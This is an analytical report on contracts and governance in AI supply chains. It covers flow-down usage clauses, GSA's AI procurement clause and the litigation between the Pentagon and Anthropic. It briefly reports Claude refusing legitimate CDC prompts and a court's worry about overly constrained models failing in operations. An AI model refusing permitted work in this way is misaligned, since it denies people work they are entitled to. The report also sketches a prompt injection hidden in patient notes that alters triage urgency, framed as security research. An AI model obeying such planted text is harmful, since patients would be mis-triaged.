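- **Public disclosure** suits general facts, such as the model's purpose and main functions. The developer publishes them once and states which version they describe.
- **Private exchange** suits test results and questions about a particular product, if necessary under a confidentiality agreement.
- **An authority or trusted third party** can receive highly sensitive material, such as details of security weaknesses. A third party could check the developer's safeguards and tell the integrator whether they are adequate without revealing them.

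The parties could set up the third-party channel by contract. Sending information to an authority instead of the provider would change who the supplier owes the duty to, so Schnurr thinks this would need regulatory guidance.

Each channel can work by "push", where the holder of the information sends it unprompted, or by "pull", where the other side asks for it. The developer should push news of an update, because the integrator may not know to ask. When the integrator investigates the chest-pain fault, it knows what it needs and can pull the relevant test results. Pushing requires the supplier to keep a current contact for every customer that depends on it, which is easier in a sequential chain, where the supplier has to notify only its neighbours.

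Large suppliers, including the project's supporters Apple and Microsoft, would benefit from a rule that limits their legal duties to direct customers, because it would spare them requests from everyone else. Even so, the practical case for sequential flows is convincing.

### When everyone has to agree

A multilateral framework can change a term for everyone at once, but only if its members approve. Suppose that 20 integrators must all accept an amendment and each has a 95% chance of accepting. The chance that all 20 accept is only 36% (0.95²⁰). Under a unanimity rule, one refusal stops the amendment for everyone, whereas in a chain of bilateral agreements it affects only the companies beyond that link.

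This calculation also assumes that the companies decide independently. Companies in the same industry often dislike the same clauses, which would make unanimous acceptance more likely than 36%. But a member that knows the others need its vote may refuse in order to win a concession. Economists call such a party a *holdout*. If only 15 of the 20 had to approve, the same amendment would pass more than 99.9% of the time by the same calculation, and no single company could block it to win a concession.

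Government debt provides evidence on how well majority rules work. When a government cannot repay its bonds, it asks the holders to accept less, and some refuse in the hope of being paid in full. Many bonds therefore contain a collective action clause, which lets a large majority of holders bind the rest. *Restructuring sovereign bonds* (Fang, Schumacher and Trebesch, 2020) covers 418 bonds from 23 restructurings. Bonds with these clauses had final holdout rates 10 to 20 percentage points lower than bonds without them. Holdouts were more common where the losses were larger, which suggests that members of an AI framework would resist the most expensive amendments most strongly.

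How votes were counted strongly affected participation in Greece's 2012 debt restructuring. Holders of each foreign-law bond with a collective action clause voted separately, and more than half of these bonds missed the required majority. Holders of 75 Greek-law bonds voted together, and a two-thirds majority across all the bonds bound every holder to take part. In simulations of three large restructurings, Fang and colleagues found that only this kind of pooled vote would have secured full participation.

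An AI framework would face the same choice. If it required a 75% majority within each role, any one of the three hosts in the illustrative market could block an amendment. If all 527 companies voted together instead, no host would have that veto, but the 500 deployers would have 95% of the votes and could impose costs on every developer. The framework might need weighted votes or a short list of matters that no majority can change. A majority would also have less power than it has over bondholders, because companies can leave a framework if they dislike the outcome.

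According to New Rules for Global Finance Coalition's *Contractual Approach*, about 30% of emerging-market government bonds had the clauses at the end of 2002, and close to 100% of new international bonds had them by early 2005. The first figure covers existing bonds and the second only new ones, but they still show that an industry can adopt standard wording within a few years without a treaty. Old contracts keep their old terms until they expire or the parties amend them.

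### Free-riding

Majority rules bind only companies that have joined, and a company may do better by staying out. Suppose a service for sharing incident reports costs €100,000 a year and saves each of the 20 integrators €15,000, whether or not that integrator pays. Together they would save €300,000, three times the cost. But seven members could cover the cost, each paying about €14,300 and gaining about €700, while the 13 outsiders would gain the full €15,000. An eighth member could leave without ending the service, so it would have no financial reason to stay. If taking part also requires €1,000 of a lawyer's time, even the seven would be better off without the agreement.

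In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) challenge the idea that free bargaining leads to efficient results when agreements cost nothing to enforce. They point out that people first decide whether to take part or free-ride, and find that even very small transaction costs can undo the efficient outcome. Hong and Lim (2016) tested the theory in an experiment and found that participants fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicted, particularly in larger groups. Free-riding is therefore a real risk for a framework, but not a reason to assume that the framework will fail.

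One remedy is to give the reports only to members, which makes joining worthwhile but leaves patients exposed if their hospital's integrator stays out. Another is to start the service only if all 20 integrators join, so that none can stay out and rely on the others. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) shows that such conditional offers can produce an efficient result but stop working when there are many parties and a small chance of error. If each company has a 1% chance of failing to reply, all 20 integrators will reply 82% of the time, but all 527 companies will do so only 0.5% of the time. A lower threshold allows for missing replies, but it makes each company's decision less important, which brings back the temptation to stay out.

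Separate contracts do not avoid the problem. Each integrator may accept a costly safety limit only if its rivals do too, and it cannot check this if the host negotiates in private. Segal finds that private offers create inefficiency because the party making them cannot credibly promise how it will treat the others. Publishing the terms helps. Tsoy describes a related failure in AI supply chains, where integrators would jointly pay the developer for more safety work but do not when each negotiates its own fee. In Tsoy's model, the developer also invests more in safety if it charges a subscription than if it charges for each unit of text.

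### Enforcement and the gaps in a contract

The right to enforce a term does little if its holder has no reason to use it. In the triage chain, only the integrator can hold the hospital to the rule on nurse confirmation, and it may not want to sue a paying customer. Common terms can give the developer a third-party right to enforce the rule. A framework can give every member that right, but members may again free-ride, each waiting for another to pay for the lawsuit. A common body with its own budget and the power to suspend members would solve this better than 527 separate rights to sue.

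Bargaining power determines which terms a company can obtain. In the illustrative market, the three hosts sign only 52 of the 1,552 agreements, yet every route from a developer to a deployer passes through a host. CERRE (2025), the think tank that also published Schnurr's papers, describes cloud and model platforms as influential intermediaries that the AI Act "barely contemplates", although they could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information. An OECD policy brief finds that the market for foundation models has been dynamic over the past three years but that structural risks to competition persist at several layers of the chain. An integrator can ask more of a developer when it has several to choose from than of a host it cannot easily replace.

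The balance of power can also shift after signing. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant that opens next to a coal mine. Their contract requires pure coal but cannot list every possible impurity. Years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. The mine may be entitled to deliver coal full of ash, and can charge a high price to stop, because the plant has no other mine nearby. Economists call this *hold-up*. The owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open, a power Hart calls *residual control*.

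An integrator that designs its triage tool around one model is in the same position as the plant. If the contract omits a type of test that later becomes important, the developer can refuse to run it or charge heavily for it. Hart says the plant could protect itself by buying the mine or by building at an equal distance from several mines. The integrator could do the equivalent of the second by keeping its tool compatible with another model, but it would then have to test both. A framework can reduce hold-up by letting a common body fill gaps in the text, though members would have to accept decisions they cannot foresee.

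Control can also depend on events. Hart cites research on start-ups whose investors gain control of the board if earnings fall below an agreed level. A triage contract could similarly let the developer decide when to update the model until the hospital records a set number of dangerous errors. After that, the hospital could insist on keeping an earlier version until the integrator had tested the new one.

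## Writing usage restrictions that pass from contract to contract

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI pass on their usage limits through bilateral agreements, so a limit binds the hospital only if every contract between the developer and the hospital includes it. Flow-down clauses carry the limit from one contract to the next, and small differences in their wording determine who must act when somebody breaks it. The published terms of three developers and one cloud company show how these clauses work and where they become weaker.

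### Who signs with whom on a model marketplace

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, runs Bedrock, which is both a host and a marketplace for other companies' models. A customer there can use a model hosted by AWS under terms agreed directly with the developer. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of its Claude models on the service, and any customer that uses one agrees to Anthropic's terms. If the triage tool ran on Claude through Bedrock, the integrator would have one contract with the developer and another with the host, and Anthropic's limits would bind it directly. For Alibaba's Qwen models, AWS is the seller and links to their licences as additional terms.

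In its service terms, AWS (2026) also requires customers to follow its Responsible AI Policy whenever they use its AI services, including third-party models. An integrator that let hospitals choose between Claude and Qwen on AWS would therefore have to follow three sets of rules.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers the end users of products built on Claude, but because a contract binds only its parties (the rule of privity), the policy binds the hospital only if the hospital's contract with the integrator includes it.

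### The parts of a flow-down clause

The following clause is an invented example from a contract between the triage model's developer and the integrator.

1. The integrator will include the developer's acceptable-use policy, as updated, in its contract with every hospital.
2. The integrator will ensure that the tool applies no urgency level until a qualified person confirms it, and will use reasonable efforts to ensure that this person reviews the case first.
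3. The integrator will check each hospital's confirmation records every month and suspend a hospital that breaks the policy.
4. The integrator will obtain from hospitals, and give the developer on request, the information that shows whether they comply.
5. The developer will announce changes to the policy 60 days before they take effect, and the integrator will forward them within five days.
6. If two policies limit the same use differently, the stricter limit applies.
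7. The developer may suspend access after a breach, for the hospital concerned alone where possible.
8. The integrator will compensate the developer for claims that result from a hospital's breach.

**Incorporation** makes a separate document part of a contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate the Usage Policy and allow the customer and its users to use the service only if they comply with it. The terms do not expressly require the customer to include the policy in its own contracts. If an integrator leaves the policy out of its contracts with hospitals, it may have no contractual right to stop a hospital that breaks the policy.

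**The standard of effort** determines when the integrator has broken its promise. An integrator that promises "reasonable efforts" breaks that promise only by doing less than a sensible company would. If it promises to "ensure" a result, it is responsible whenever that result isn't achieved, however careful it was.

Anthropic's terms for Bedrock have become stricter. The September 2024 version asked customers to use "reasonable efforts to ensure" that their users complied (Anthropic, 2024). By August 2025, the terms had their current wording, under which users "may only use" the service in compliance. OpenAI's customers must promise that they "will not permit" end users to break OpenAI's policies. Under the licence from xAI (2025), the developer of Grok, the customer is responsible for each end user.

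Suppose a hospital secretly lets the triage tool work without a nurse at night. Under the 2024 wording, an integrator that had trained the hospital and checked its records would probably not be in breach. Under "will not permit", it could argue that it did not permit something it didn't know about. However, OpenAI and Anthropic also make the customer responsible for all activity under its account, which weakens that argument. But "responsible" could mean either that the customer must pay for a user's breach or only that the developer will not pay.

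A drafter can avoid the doubt by matching the standard to what each company controls, as the example does. The integrator builds the confirmation button, so it can ensure that the button works, but it can't ensure that a nurse reads the case. It should therefore promise specific steps, such as training and monthly checks, and the hospital should promise the review itself.

Monitoring has to be able to detect breaches of the specific restriction. If a contract requires a nurse to review the urgency levels an AI tool assigns, only the tool's own records would reveal that a nurse confirmed 40 of them in a minute, too fast to have reviewed them. The developer's monitoring is designed for other dangers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that look for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities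 and signs of stolen passwords. Those systems would not detect that a nurse's review was missing.

**Information rights** let one company ask another how it uses the model. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests, including requests to verify their identity and use. AWS sends its questions to the email address on the customer's account and, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, may suspend a customer that doesn't respond. The triage tool could therefore stop working if nobody reads that mailbox. These rights fall short of an audit, in which the company or its auditor examines the records directly. The integrator cannot answer questions about a hospital unless its own contract gives it access to the hospital's records, preferably without patients' names.

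**Updates** can leave companies with different versions of the same rule. Changes to Anthropic's terms take effect 30 days after it posts the new version or notifies the customer, or immediately if they respond to new law. Anthropic emails its customers when it updates the Usage Policy, but the hospital is not its customer and depends on the integrator to pass on the notice.

An **order of precedence** determines which document prevails in a conflict. In OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), for example, the service terms override the customer's main agreement. Such a rule binds only the parties that agreed to it, so OpenAI cannot use it to override a host's policy. If one policy is stricter than the other, the integrator can comply with both by following the stricter one, but this doesn't work if their duties contradict each other. A hospital might forbid anyone to store patients' notes, for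 instance, while Anthropic requires 30 days' storage for some models. The contract should then bar the integrator from using the model until the companies have resolved the conflict.

**Suspension and termination** enforce the clause, but they can also harm people who did not break it. Anthropic may suspend some or all of a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer or any user is breaking the policy, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. One hospital's breach could therefore stop the triage tool in every hospital that uses it. The integrator should give each hospital separate access that it can switch off, and each hospital should have a plan for triage by nurses alone. Milder sanctions also help. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an automated record of changes to the policy, shows that the latest revision added warnings and access limits to a list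 that already included throttling, suspension and termination.

**Indemnity** is a promise to cover another company's losses from a claim. Anthropic's customers must defend Anthropic against third-party claims about users' breaches of the policy, except to the extent that Anthropic's own breach or violation of law caused the claim. The terms cap each side's liability at a year's fees, but the cap does not apply to indemnities. If a court awarded €2 million on such a claim and the integrator's contract capped the hospital's liability at €100,000, the integrator would bear the other €1.9 million, even though the hospital broke the rule. Anthropic indemnifies its customers only against intellectual-property claims, so its indemnity would not cover a claim over an injured patient.

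### One restriction on its way to the hospital

The rule that a nurse must confirm every urgency level closely resembles a real one in Anthropic's policy, which lists triage among its high-risk uses. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone acts on it, and the patient must learn that AI was involved. The table shows how that rule reaches the emergency department. Its last two rows are invented.

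| Document | Wording | What has weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A qualified person reviews each recommendation and can change it; the patient learns that AI was involved | Nothing yet |
| AWS's policy | The customer assesses the risks and puts "appropriate human oversight" and testing in place | No review of each case and no notice to the patient |
| Integrator's contract with the hospital | "Clinical decisions remain the hospital's responsibility" | Assigns blame without requiring a review |
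| Hospital's instruction to nurses | "Confirm the suggested level promptly" | Rewards speed over checking |

AWS's Responsible AI Policy (2025) covers medical diagnosis and other health decisions in softer wording than Anthropic's terms. The difference does no harm if the integrator has also accepted and read Anthropic's terms. But an integrator that checks only AWS's policy may conclude that occasional spot checks are enough. If a host resold a model solely under its own terms, the developer's stricter rule would not bind the integrator.

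The two policies also differ in what they forbid. AWS bans the use of AI for a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation, while Anthropic bans designing, producing or testing weapons. A customer can therefore comply with the host's policy and still breach the developer's. Anthropic may tailor its limits for some government customers, but its dispute with the Pentagon shows how contentious such limits can become.

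The integrator's contract weakens the triage rule most. Its sentence about clinical decisions resembles one in AWS's policy that makes customers and their end users responsible for all decisions based on the AI service. This wording helps the supplier in a dispute but doesn't require the hospital to do anything.

The integrator may also be unable to see how the hospital uses the tool's output. It can record each click if nurses work in the triage tool, but it sees only a stream of requests if the hospital feeds the output directly into its own patient-tracking software. The integrator could refuse to provide the output in that form, or require the hospital to send back a record of each confirmation.

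A contract can also fall out of date when it copies a policy that later changes. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) describes a September 2025 revision that limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing uses, so a tool that showed its suggestions only to nurses could be read as exempt. The November 2026 text drops that limit. But if a hospital's contract copied the 2025 wording without adding "as updated", the hospital might still have no contractual duty of review.

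### What one policy change asks of each company

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective 12 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reported that the company was examining whether AI systems might have interests that deserve moral consideration. The ban is a useful test of the contracts because it was new, applied to every product built on Claude and had no equivalent in AWS's policy.

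Anthropic had the simplest task because it controls its own applications. Claude may end extreme conversations in Claude.ai and Claude Code, the company's chat and programming products. AWS did not need to change its own policy because Bedrock customers accept Anthropic's terms directly. AWS's automated systems may look for breaches of a model provider's policy as well as its own, but AWS does not promise to catch every kind of breach.

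Integrators would have more to do. The maker of the triage tool could add a line to its contracts and expect no trouble, because nurses enter notes and do not chat with the model. The maker of a companion chatbot would have to tell its users about the rule, decide what counts as "sustained", and offer a way to appeal. It would also have to store conversations long enough to recognise a pattern, which may conflict with a promise to delete them at once. A deployer such as the hospital would need only a sentence in its staff rules.

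An integrator that copies the ban should also spell out its exceptions, because the policy contains only the ban. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, quotes the announcement as exempting ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research. But Anthropic's commercial terms define the contract as the terms and the documents they incorporate, which seems to leave out the announcement. The word "needless" in the ban probably covers the same exceptions, but if they aren't written down, a novelist who uses the integrator's writing tool for a torture scene may seem to be in breach.

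Anthropic gave 35 days' notice, which was short for a change that had to pass through a chain of agreements. An integrator that had promised its own customers 60 days' notice could not have bound them before 7 December, even if it wrote to them on the day of the announcement. For 25 days, it would have been answerable to Anthropic for a rule that did not yet bind its customers.

### What is known about enforcement

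There is little evidence on how usage restrictions are enforced. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examined the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions, but the developers rarely disclosed how they enforced them.

Newer data mostly concern chat applications. Anthropic publishes reports under the EU's Digital Services Act on content moderation, enforcement actions and complaints, including one for May to December 2025. These reports cover certain features of Claude.ai, so they cannot show how often an integrator's customers break the rules or what happens when they do. According to Goa, Anthropic had not published how often Claude ends a conversation, even in its own applications. AWS explains how its abuse detection works but does not say how many customers it has suspended.

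Anthropic reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some cases involved stolen login details of business customers. A flow-down clause does not bind the thief, who never agreed to it. AWS still makes customers responsible for unauthorised activity under their accounts, unless AWS's own breach of the agreement caused it. For this kind of misuse, secure passwords and fast detection matter more than the wording of the policy.

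A company that relies on a supplier's policy should ask for the missing figures before it signs. The most useful figures would be how many business accounts the supplier warned or suspended in the past year, broken down by the rule breached, and how many appeals succeeded.

### Remedies against a user without a contract

When the hospital drops the nurse check, the developer has to start with the integrator. It can suspend the integrator's access, claim under the indemnity if a third party sues, or claim damages if the integrator broke a promise of its own. Damages are likely to be small, because the patient suffers the harm and the developer may have no provable loss. A court order to restore the check would be more useful, and Anthropic's terms preserve the right to seek one against its customers. All of these remedies put pressure on the integrator in the hope that it will act against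 the hospital.

The developer's remedies outside the contract are less certain. In England and many US states, a company that knowingly induces another to break a contract may have to pay damages, but the developer would need to show that the hospital knew what the integrator had promised. Copyright may not help, since Henderson and Lemley doubt that it protects model weights or outputs.

A third-party-rights clause in the integrator's contract with the hospital would give the developer a direct claim. The developer would take on no duties in return, so the clause suits companies that want to avoid a direct relationship with end users. xAI's licence, for instance, expressly rules out a direct contract with them.

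AI companies already use third-party beneficiary clauses to protect companies from claims. Anthropic's *Terms of Service Updates* explain that its consumer terms make its suppliers and distributors third-party beneficiaries of certain disclaimers and limits on liability. A right to enforce safety limits would use the same legal device, but the developer would also need a way to find out about breaches.

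Technical blocking works without a lawsuit or even a contract. Anthropic designates its most capable public and limited-access models as "Covered Models", and Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the same monitoring rules to them on every cloud platform. By default, prompts and outputs must be kept for at least 30 days, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock enforces this by rejecting every request to Claude Fable 5 and its successors until the customer changes a setting to let AWS store and review the customer's data, or obtains an exemption.

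A block of this kind applies even if a contract omits it, but its conditions can change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers had to share their data with Anthropic at the launch in June 2026. AWS now does the review and does not share the content with Anthropic. Under a scheme Anthropic announced in September, eligible customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts and receive the alerts themselves. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data* reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar option a month earlier.

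These changes protect confidential data, including patients' notes, but give the developer less access to the evidence. If alerts go only to the integrator, the developer depends on the integrator to act against its own paying customers. The flow-down clause should therefore state which alerts the integrator must report and how soon.

Blocking also works only for conduct that a machine can observe. A filter can block a request for help with a weapon, but neither the developer nor the host can tell whether a nurse has looked at the screen. The integrator enforces that rule with its confirmation button.

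### When strict enforcement gets in the way of research

Klyman warned that strict enforcement can limit researchers' access to models. Suppose a security researcher wants to know whether a hidden instruction in a patient's notes could change the urgency level that the triage tool assigns. The test requires an attempt to manipulate the model, which Anthropic's policy forbids unless Anthropic has authorised it in advance. A researcher who fears losing access may not run the test, and an attacker could then find the weakness first.

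The reply is that a strict policy can still allow research. Anthropic's policy permits security testing on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test. The company also lets cybersecurity and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes. These exceptions answer much of the objection, but the developer decides who qualifies and could turn away a critic of its models.

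Exceptions can also fail to pass along the chain. AWS forbids users to intentionally circumvent safety filters, and its Responsible AI Policy has no exception for research. Someone with Anthropic's permission to test Claude could still break AWS's rule by running the test on Bedrock. A flow-down clause should therefore include the research exception along with the ban, and the host and integrator should agree to honour the developer's authorisation. An independent reviewer for rejected applications would address the conflict of interest.

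### Signs that a clause will fail

- The integrator must follow the policy, but no term obliges it to put the policy into its contracts with deployers.
- A later contract replaces a specific action with a general phrase, such as "appropriate oversight" for the review of each case.
- A company promises to "ensure" something that only another company's staff control, or promises "reasonable efforts" without listing any steps.
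- No company records the fact that would reveal a breach.
- A company must answer questions about users whose records it has no right to see.
- Deployers are entitled to longer notice of changes than the integrator receives.
- The ban appears in every contract, but its exceptions appear only in an announcement or in the first contract.
- Two policies cover the same use and nobody has compared them.
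- The only sanction is to cut off every deployer at once.
- The integrator's liability to the developer has no cap, while the deployer's liability to the integrator does.

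## When a government buyer overrides the supplier's terms

Developers normally set usage limits for deployers, but a powerful buyer can demand its own terms. Two US government buyers did so in 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, wrote a clause that gives AI suppliers new duties and overrides their standard terms. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on the use of Claude and, when the company refused, barred its products from military systems.

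### GSA's first two drafts

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 sets rules for AI systems that handle government data. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), required officials to insert the clause in contracts for AI capabilities. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares that draft with the version GSA published for comment on 17 June.

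The June draft narrowed the March draft's scope from every kind of AI system to large language models (LLMs) and relaxed its outright ban on foreign components, allowing incidental ones that brought no security risk or foreign control. Both drafts barred a model from refusing a request because of a supplier's discretionary policies, though neither could force anyone to retrain the model.

The June draft also introduced four flow-down clauses, one each for LLM developers, system operators, system integrators and service providers. Suppose the hospital in the triage example belongs to a federal agency and buys the tool under a GSA contract. The integrator is then the *prime contractor*, the company that signs with the government. Under the draft, the integrator would have had to pass one set of duties to the developer and another to the host, and a company with two roles would have received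 two sets. It could instead have collected attestations from suppliers confirming that they had implemented the duties. Defence contracts already pass cybersecurity duties to subcontractors in a similar way.

### Industry's objections

GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that many companies thought the draft put duties on the wrong party, but they disagreed about which party that was.

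Nvidia argued that the publisher of an open model could not carry out the duties in a flow-down clause, because it may have no relationship with the government and may never receive government data. It concluded that the rule would exclude open models from government contracts. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, objected to being held responsible for models it does not control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement similarly said that contractors generally cannot guarantee that a model is neutral or stop its commercial provider from having staff review content.

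PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed some of the June changes but called the flow-down unworkable for developers of open-weight models. It also warned that compliance costs could fall disproportionately on small businesses.

Each objection is reasonable on its own, but GSA could not accept all of them in full. If neither the company that trains a model nor the company that supplies it to the government is responsible for how the model behaves, the hospital bears the risk.

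### What GSA changed

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a *class deviation*, a policy that takes effect before formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and officials may also add it to existing ones. The table draws on Letson and colleagues for the drafts, and on Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) for the final text.

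| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI systems | LLMs, unless they are incidental or part of a common product | LLMs that are a material feature and handle government data |
| Who receives the flow-down | No role-based clauses | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Vetting of suppliers | No separate duty | "Due diligence" | "Best efforts" at due diligence |
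| What the contractor must report within 72 hours | No such duty | Any known breach in the supply chain | Material violations |
| Foreign technology | Banned | Allowed under conditions | Conditions remain, but contractors need not pass them on for some open models |
| Contractor's liability for removal costs after termination for cause | No cap | Percentage left blank | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

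The most important change is in the second row. Nvidia had argued that obligations should follow the data rather than "the model's authorship", and GSA largely agreed. The final clause drops the definitions of the four roles. A subcontractor is now any firm that both supplies goods or services in connection with the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. The flow-down applies to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI.

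"Best efforts" sounds stricter than "due diligence", but it is still a promise to try, not a guarantee. The contractor shows compliance through flow-down clauses, attestations and records of its checks. It remains responsible for implementing the clause, so careful vetting may not excuse the contractor if a supplier fails.

Some companies and advocacy groups had also objected to the June draft's "unbiased AI principles", under which a contractor could have lost its contract. The final clause mostly replaces them with "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the result a better balance but warns that an official could still use the wording to coerce a vendor (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The government can test models for "unsolicited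 ideological content", a phrase critics find hard to interpret.

### The final clause and the triage tool

In the triage example, the host processes the nurses' notes, so it must receive the flow-down if it helps to deploy or operate the model. The developer appears to fall outside the definition of a subcontractor if the model runs on the host's servers and the developer never receives the notes.

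This makes sense for confidentiality, because a developer can't leak notes it never had, but it works less well for safety. The integrator must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that significantly increases bias, weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers worse. The developer will probably know first, but the clause may not require it to tell anyone. The integrator therefore needs its own agreement with the developer, or with the host if it has no contract with the developer, requiring notice within, say, two days.

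The 72-hour notice creates a similar problem. If the host also had 72 hours to report a violation to the integrator, the integrator could learn of it just as its own deadline expired. A 24-hour deadline for the host would leave the integrator two days to investigate. Statutes may set additional deadlines for the same event.

When compliance depends on how the model is configured, the contractor has to supply guidance and the technical means, but the hospital may be the one choosing the settings. The hospital also needs its plan for triage by nurses alone, because the government can suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier resolved performance problems.

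GSA's clause overrides a contractor's policies, terms of service and click-through agreements where they conflict with it. This resolves a conflict between the hospital and the integrator, but the clause does not bind a developer that never accepted it. An integrator that obeys the government could still lose access to the model for breaking the developer's policy. Before bidding, the integrator should ask the developer to accept the clause or grant an exception to its policy.

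The ban on refusals in the two drafts would have conflicted with many acceptable-use policies. Suppliers should check whether the final text keeps it, since GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison.

The final clause distinguishes three kinds of open technology. A *fully open model* has its architecture, parameters, code and datasets available for public inspection. An *open-weight model*, under GSA's definition, has public parameters, but its training code and data are not public. An *open-LLM component* is free, openly licensed software that forms part of an LLM system. Contractors are exempt from passing on the rules about foreign origin and control for fully open models and open-LLM components, but not for open-weight models.

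The final text therefore meets only part of the industry's request. A publisher that releases an open-weight model and never handles government data seems to be exempt from the flow-down, which was Nvidia's main concern. But the integrator or host that runs the model may still have to show that it satisfies the rules on foreign control. Many publishers release parameters without their training data, so the narrower exception could leave out much of what people usually call open AI.

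### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

GSA's clause adds duties for suppliers, whereas the Pentagon wanted to remove duties a supplier had placed on its customer. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has accessed Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic loosened its usage policy for this work to allow offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

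In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term letting the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include similar wording. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Anthropic based its case on what the model could do. It did not consider Claude reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could reveal about people, so a lawful surveillance programme could still be harmful.

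In making the Pentagon's case, Hegseth said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, the company's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. A military has good reason to avoid a contract that requires a phone call in the middle of an operation.

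On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. In March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, a legal label that lets the government keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems.

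### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two different laws to make the designation, so two courts reviewed it. On 27 August, Lin struck down the designation made under section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that the statute targets covert acts, and that a company does not commit one by openly insisting on a contract term.

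The technical evidence also favoured Anthropic. The company cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining concern was distrust of the company, which Lin found was mainly a response to Anthropic's public criticism. Lin therefore also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. Michael weakened the government's case by emailing Anthropic the day after the designation to say that a deal was "very close".

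On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. This designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the majority read to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the person needs no bad motive. Anthropic might have no remote switch, but it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot rely on old versions forever.

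The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, but the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin attributed the decision mainly to Anthropic's public statements, while the majority attributed it to the company's refusal of a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. The concern has some basis, because the commercial version of Claude refused certain prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. But the two prohibitions in the military contracts existed only as written terms, and the monitoring in Claude Gov could not block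 anything. If a new version refused too much, the Pentagon could find that out in testing and decline to deploy it.

The majority's argument about training is also hard to limit to Anthropic, since every developer shapes its next model through training. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that verbs such as "sabotage" in the statute imply deceptive acts, and that Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's honest enforcement of limits on use. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The technology trade association CCIA similarly argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors.

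On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required. The majority had considered any lack of notice harmless, because Anthropic later received the Pentagon's evidence, responded to it and lost.

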